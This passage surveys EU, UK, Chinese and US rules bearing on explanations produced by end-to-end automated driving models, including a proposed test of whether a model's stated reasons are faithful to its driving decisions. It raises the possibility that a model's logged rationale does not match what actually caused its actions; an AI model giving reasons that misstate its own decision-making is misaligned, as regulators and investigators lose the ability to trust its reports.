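The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets the European Union's own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It calls for documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks and reports of data from vehicles in use. The Commission's draft *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021) asked manufacturers to describe the software's architecture and how they had determined that it carried out the intended logic. An end-to-end model has no separately written logic to describe. A manufacturer might be tempted to submit sample rationales instead, but these show only the text the model produces, not how it makes driving decisions.

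Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds its own system for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and regulating vehicles in use. He expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and makes it an offence for a company to give false or misleading safety information. A company that blamed a crash on the reason in its log, when its own replays pointed to a different cause, could be taking a legal risk.

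In January, China's representative told the UN working group that the country had prepared a national regulation that builds on the draft of GTR 26 and adds more detailed provisions. The published meeting report doesn't mention whether any of these provisions concern explanations. For crash reconstruction, China has a mandatory standard for DSSAD recorders, GB 44497-2024.

No American federal rule requires an automated system to explain itself, though NHTSA can demand explanations from the manufacturer during an investigation, as it did from Waymo. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until 31 July 2027. The possible chapters it lists cover safety cases, validation, and data capture and reporting, but not explanation. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state rules with a federal framework.

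The Alliance points out that federal vehicle safety standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own cars. A binding American standard on rationales would also have to meet this requirement. A rule that "the stated reason must be faithful" would not, so NHTSA would have to define a test procedure, such as erasing the named object from a fixed set of recorded scenes and counting how often the planned path changes.
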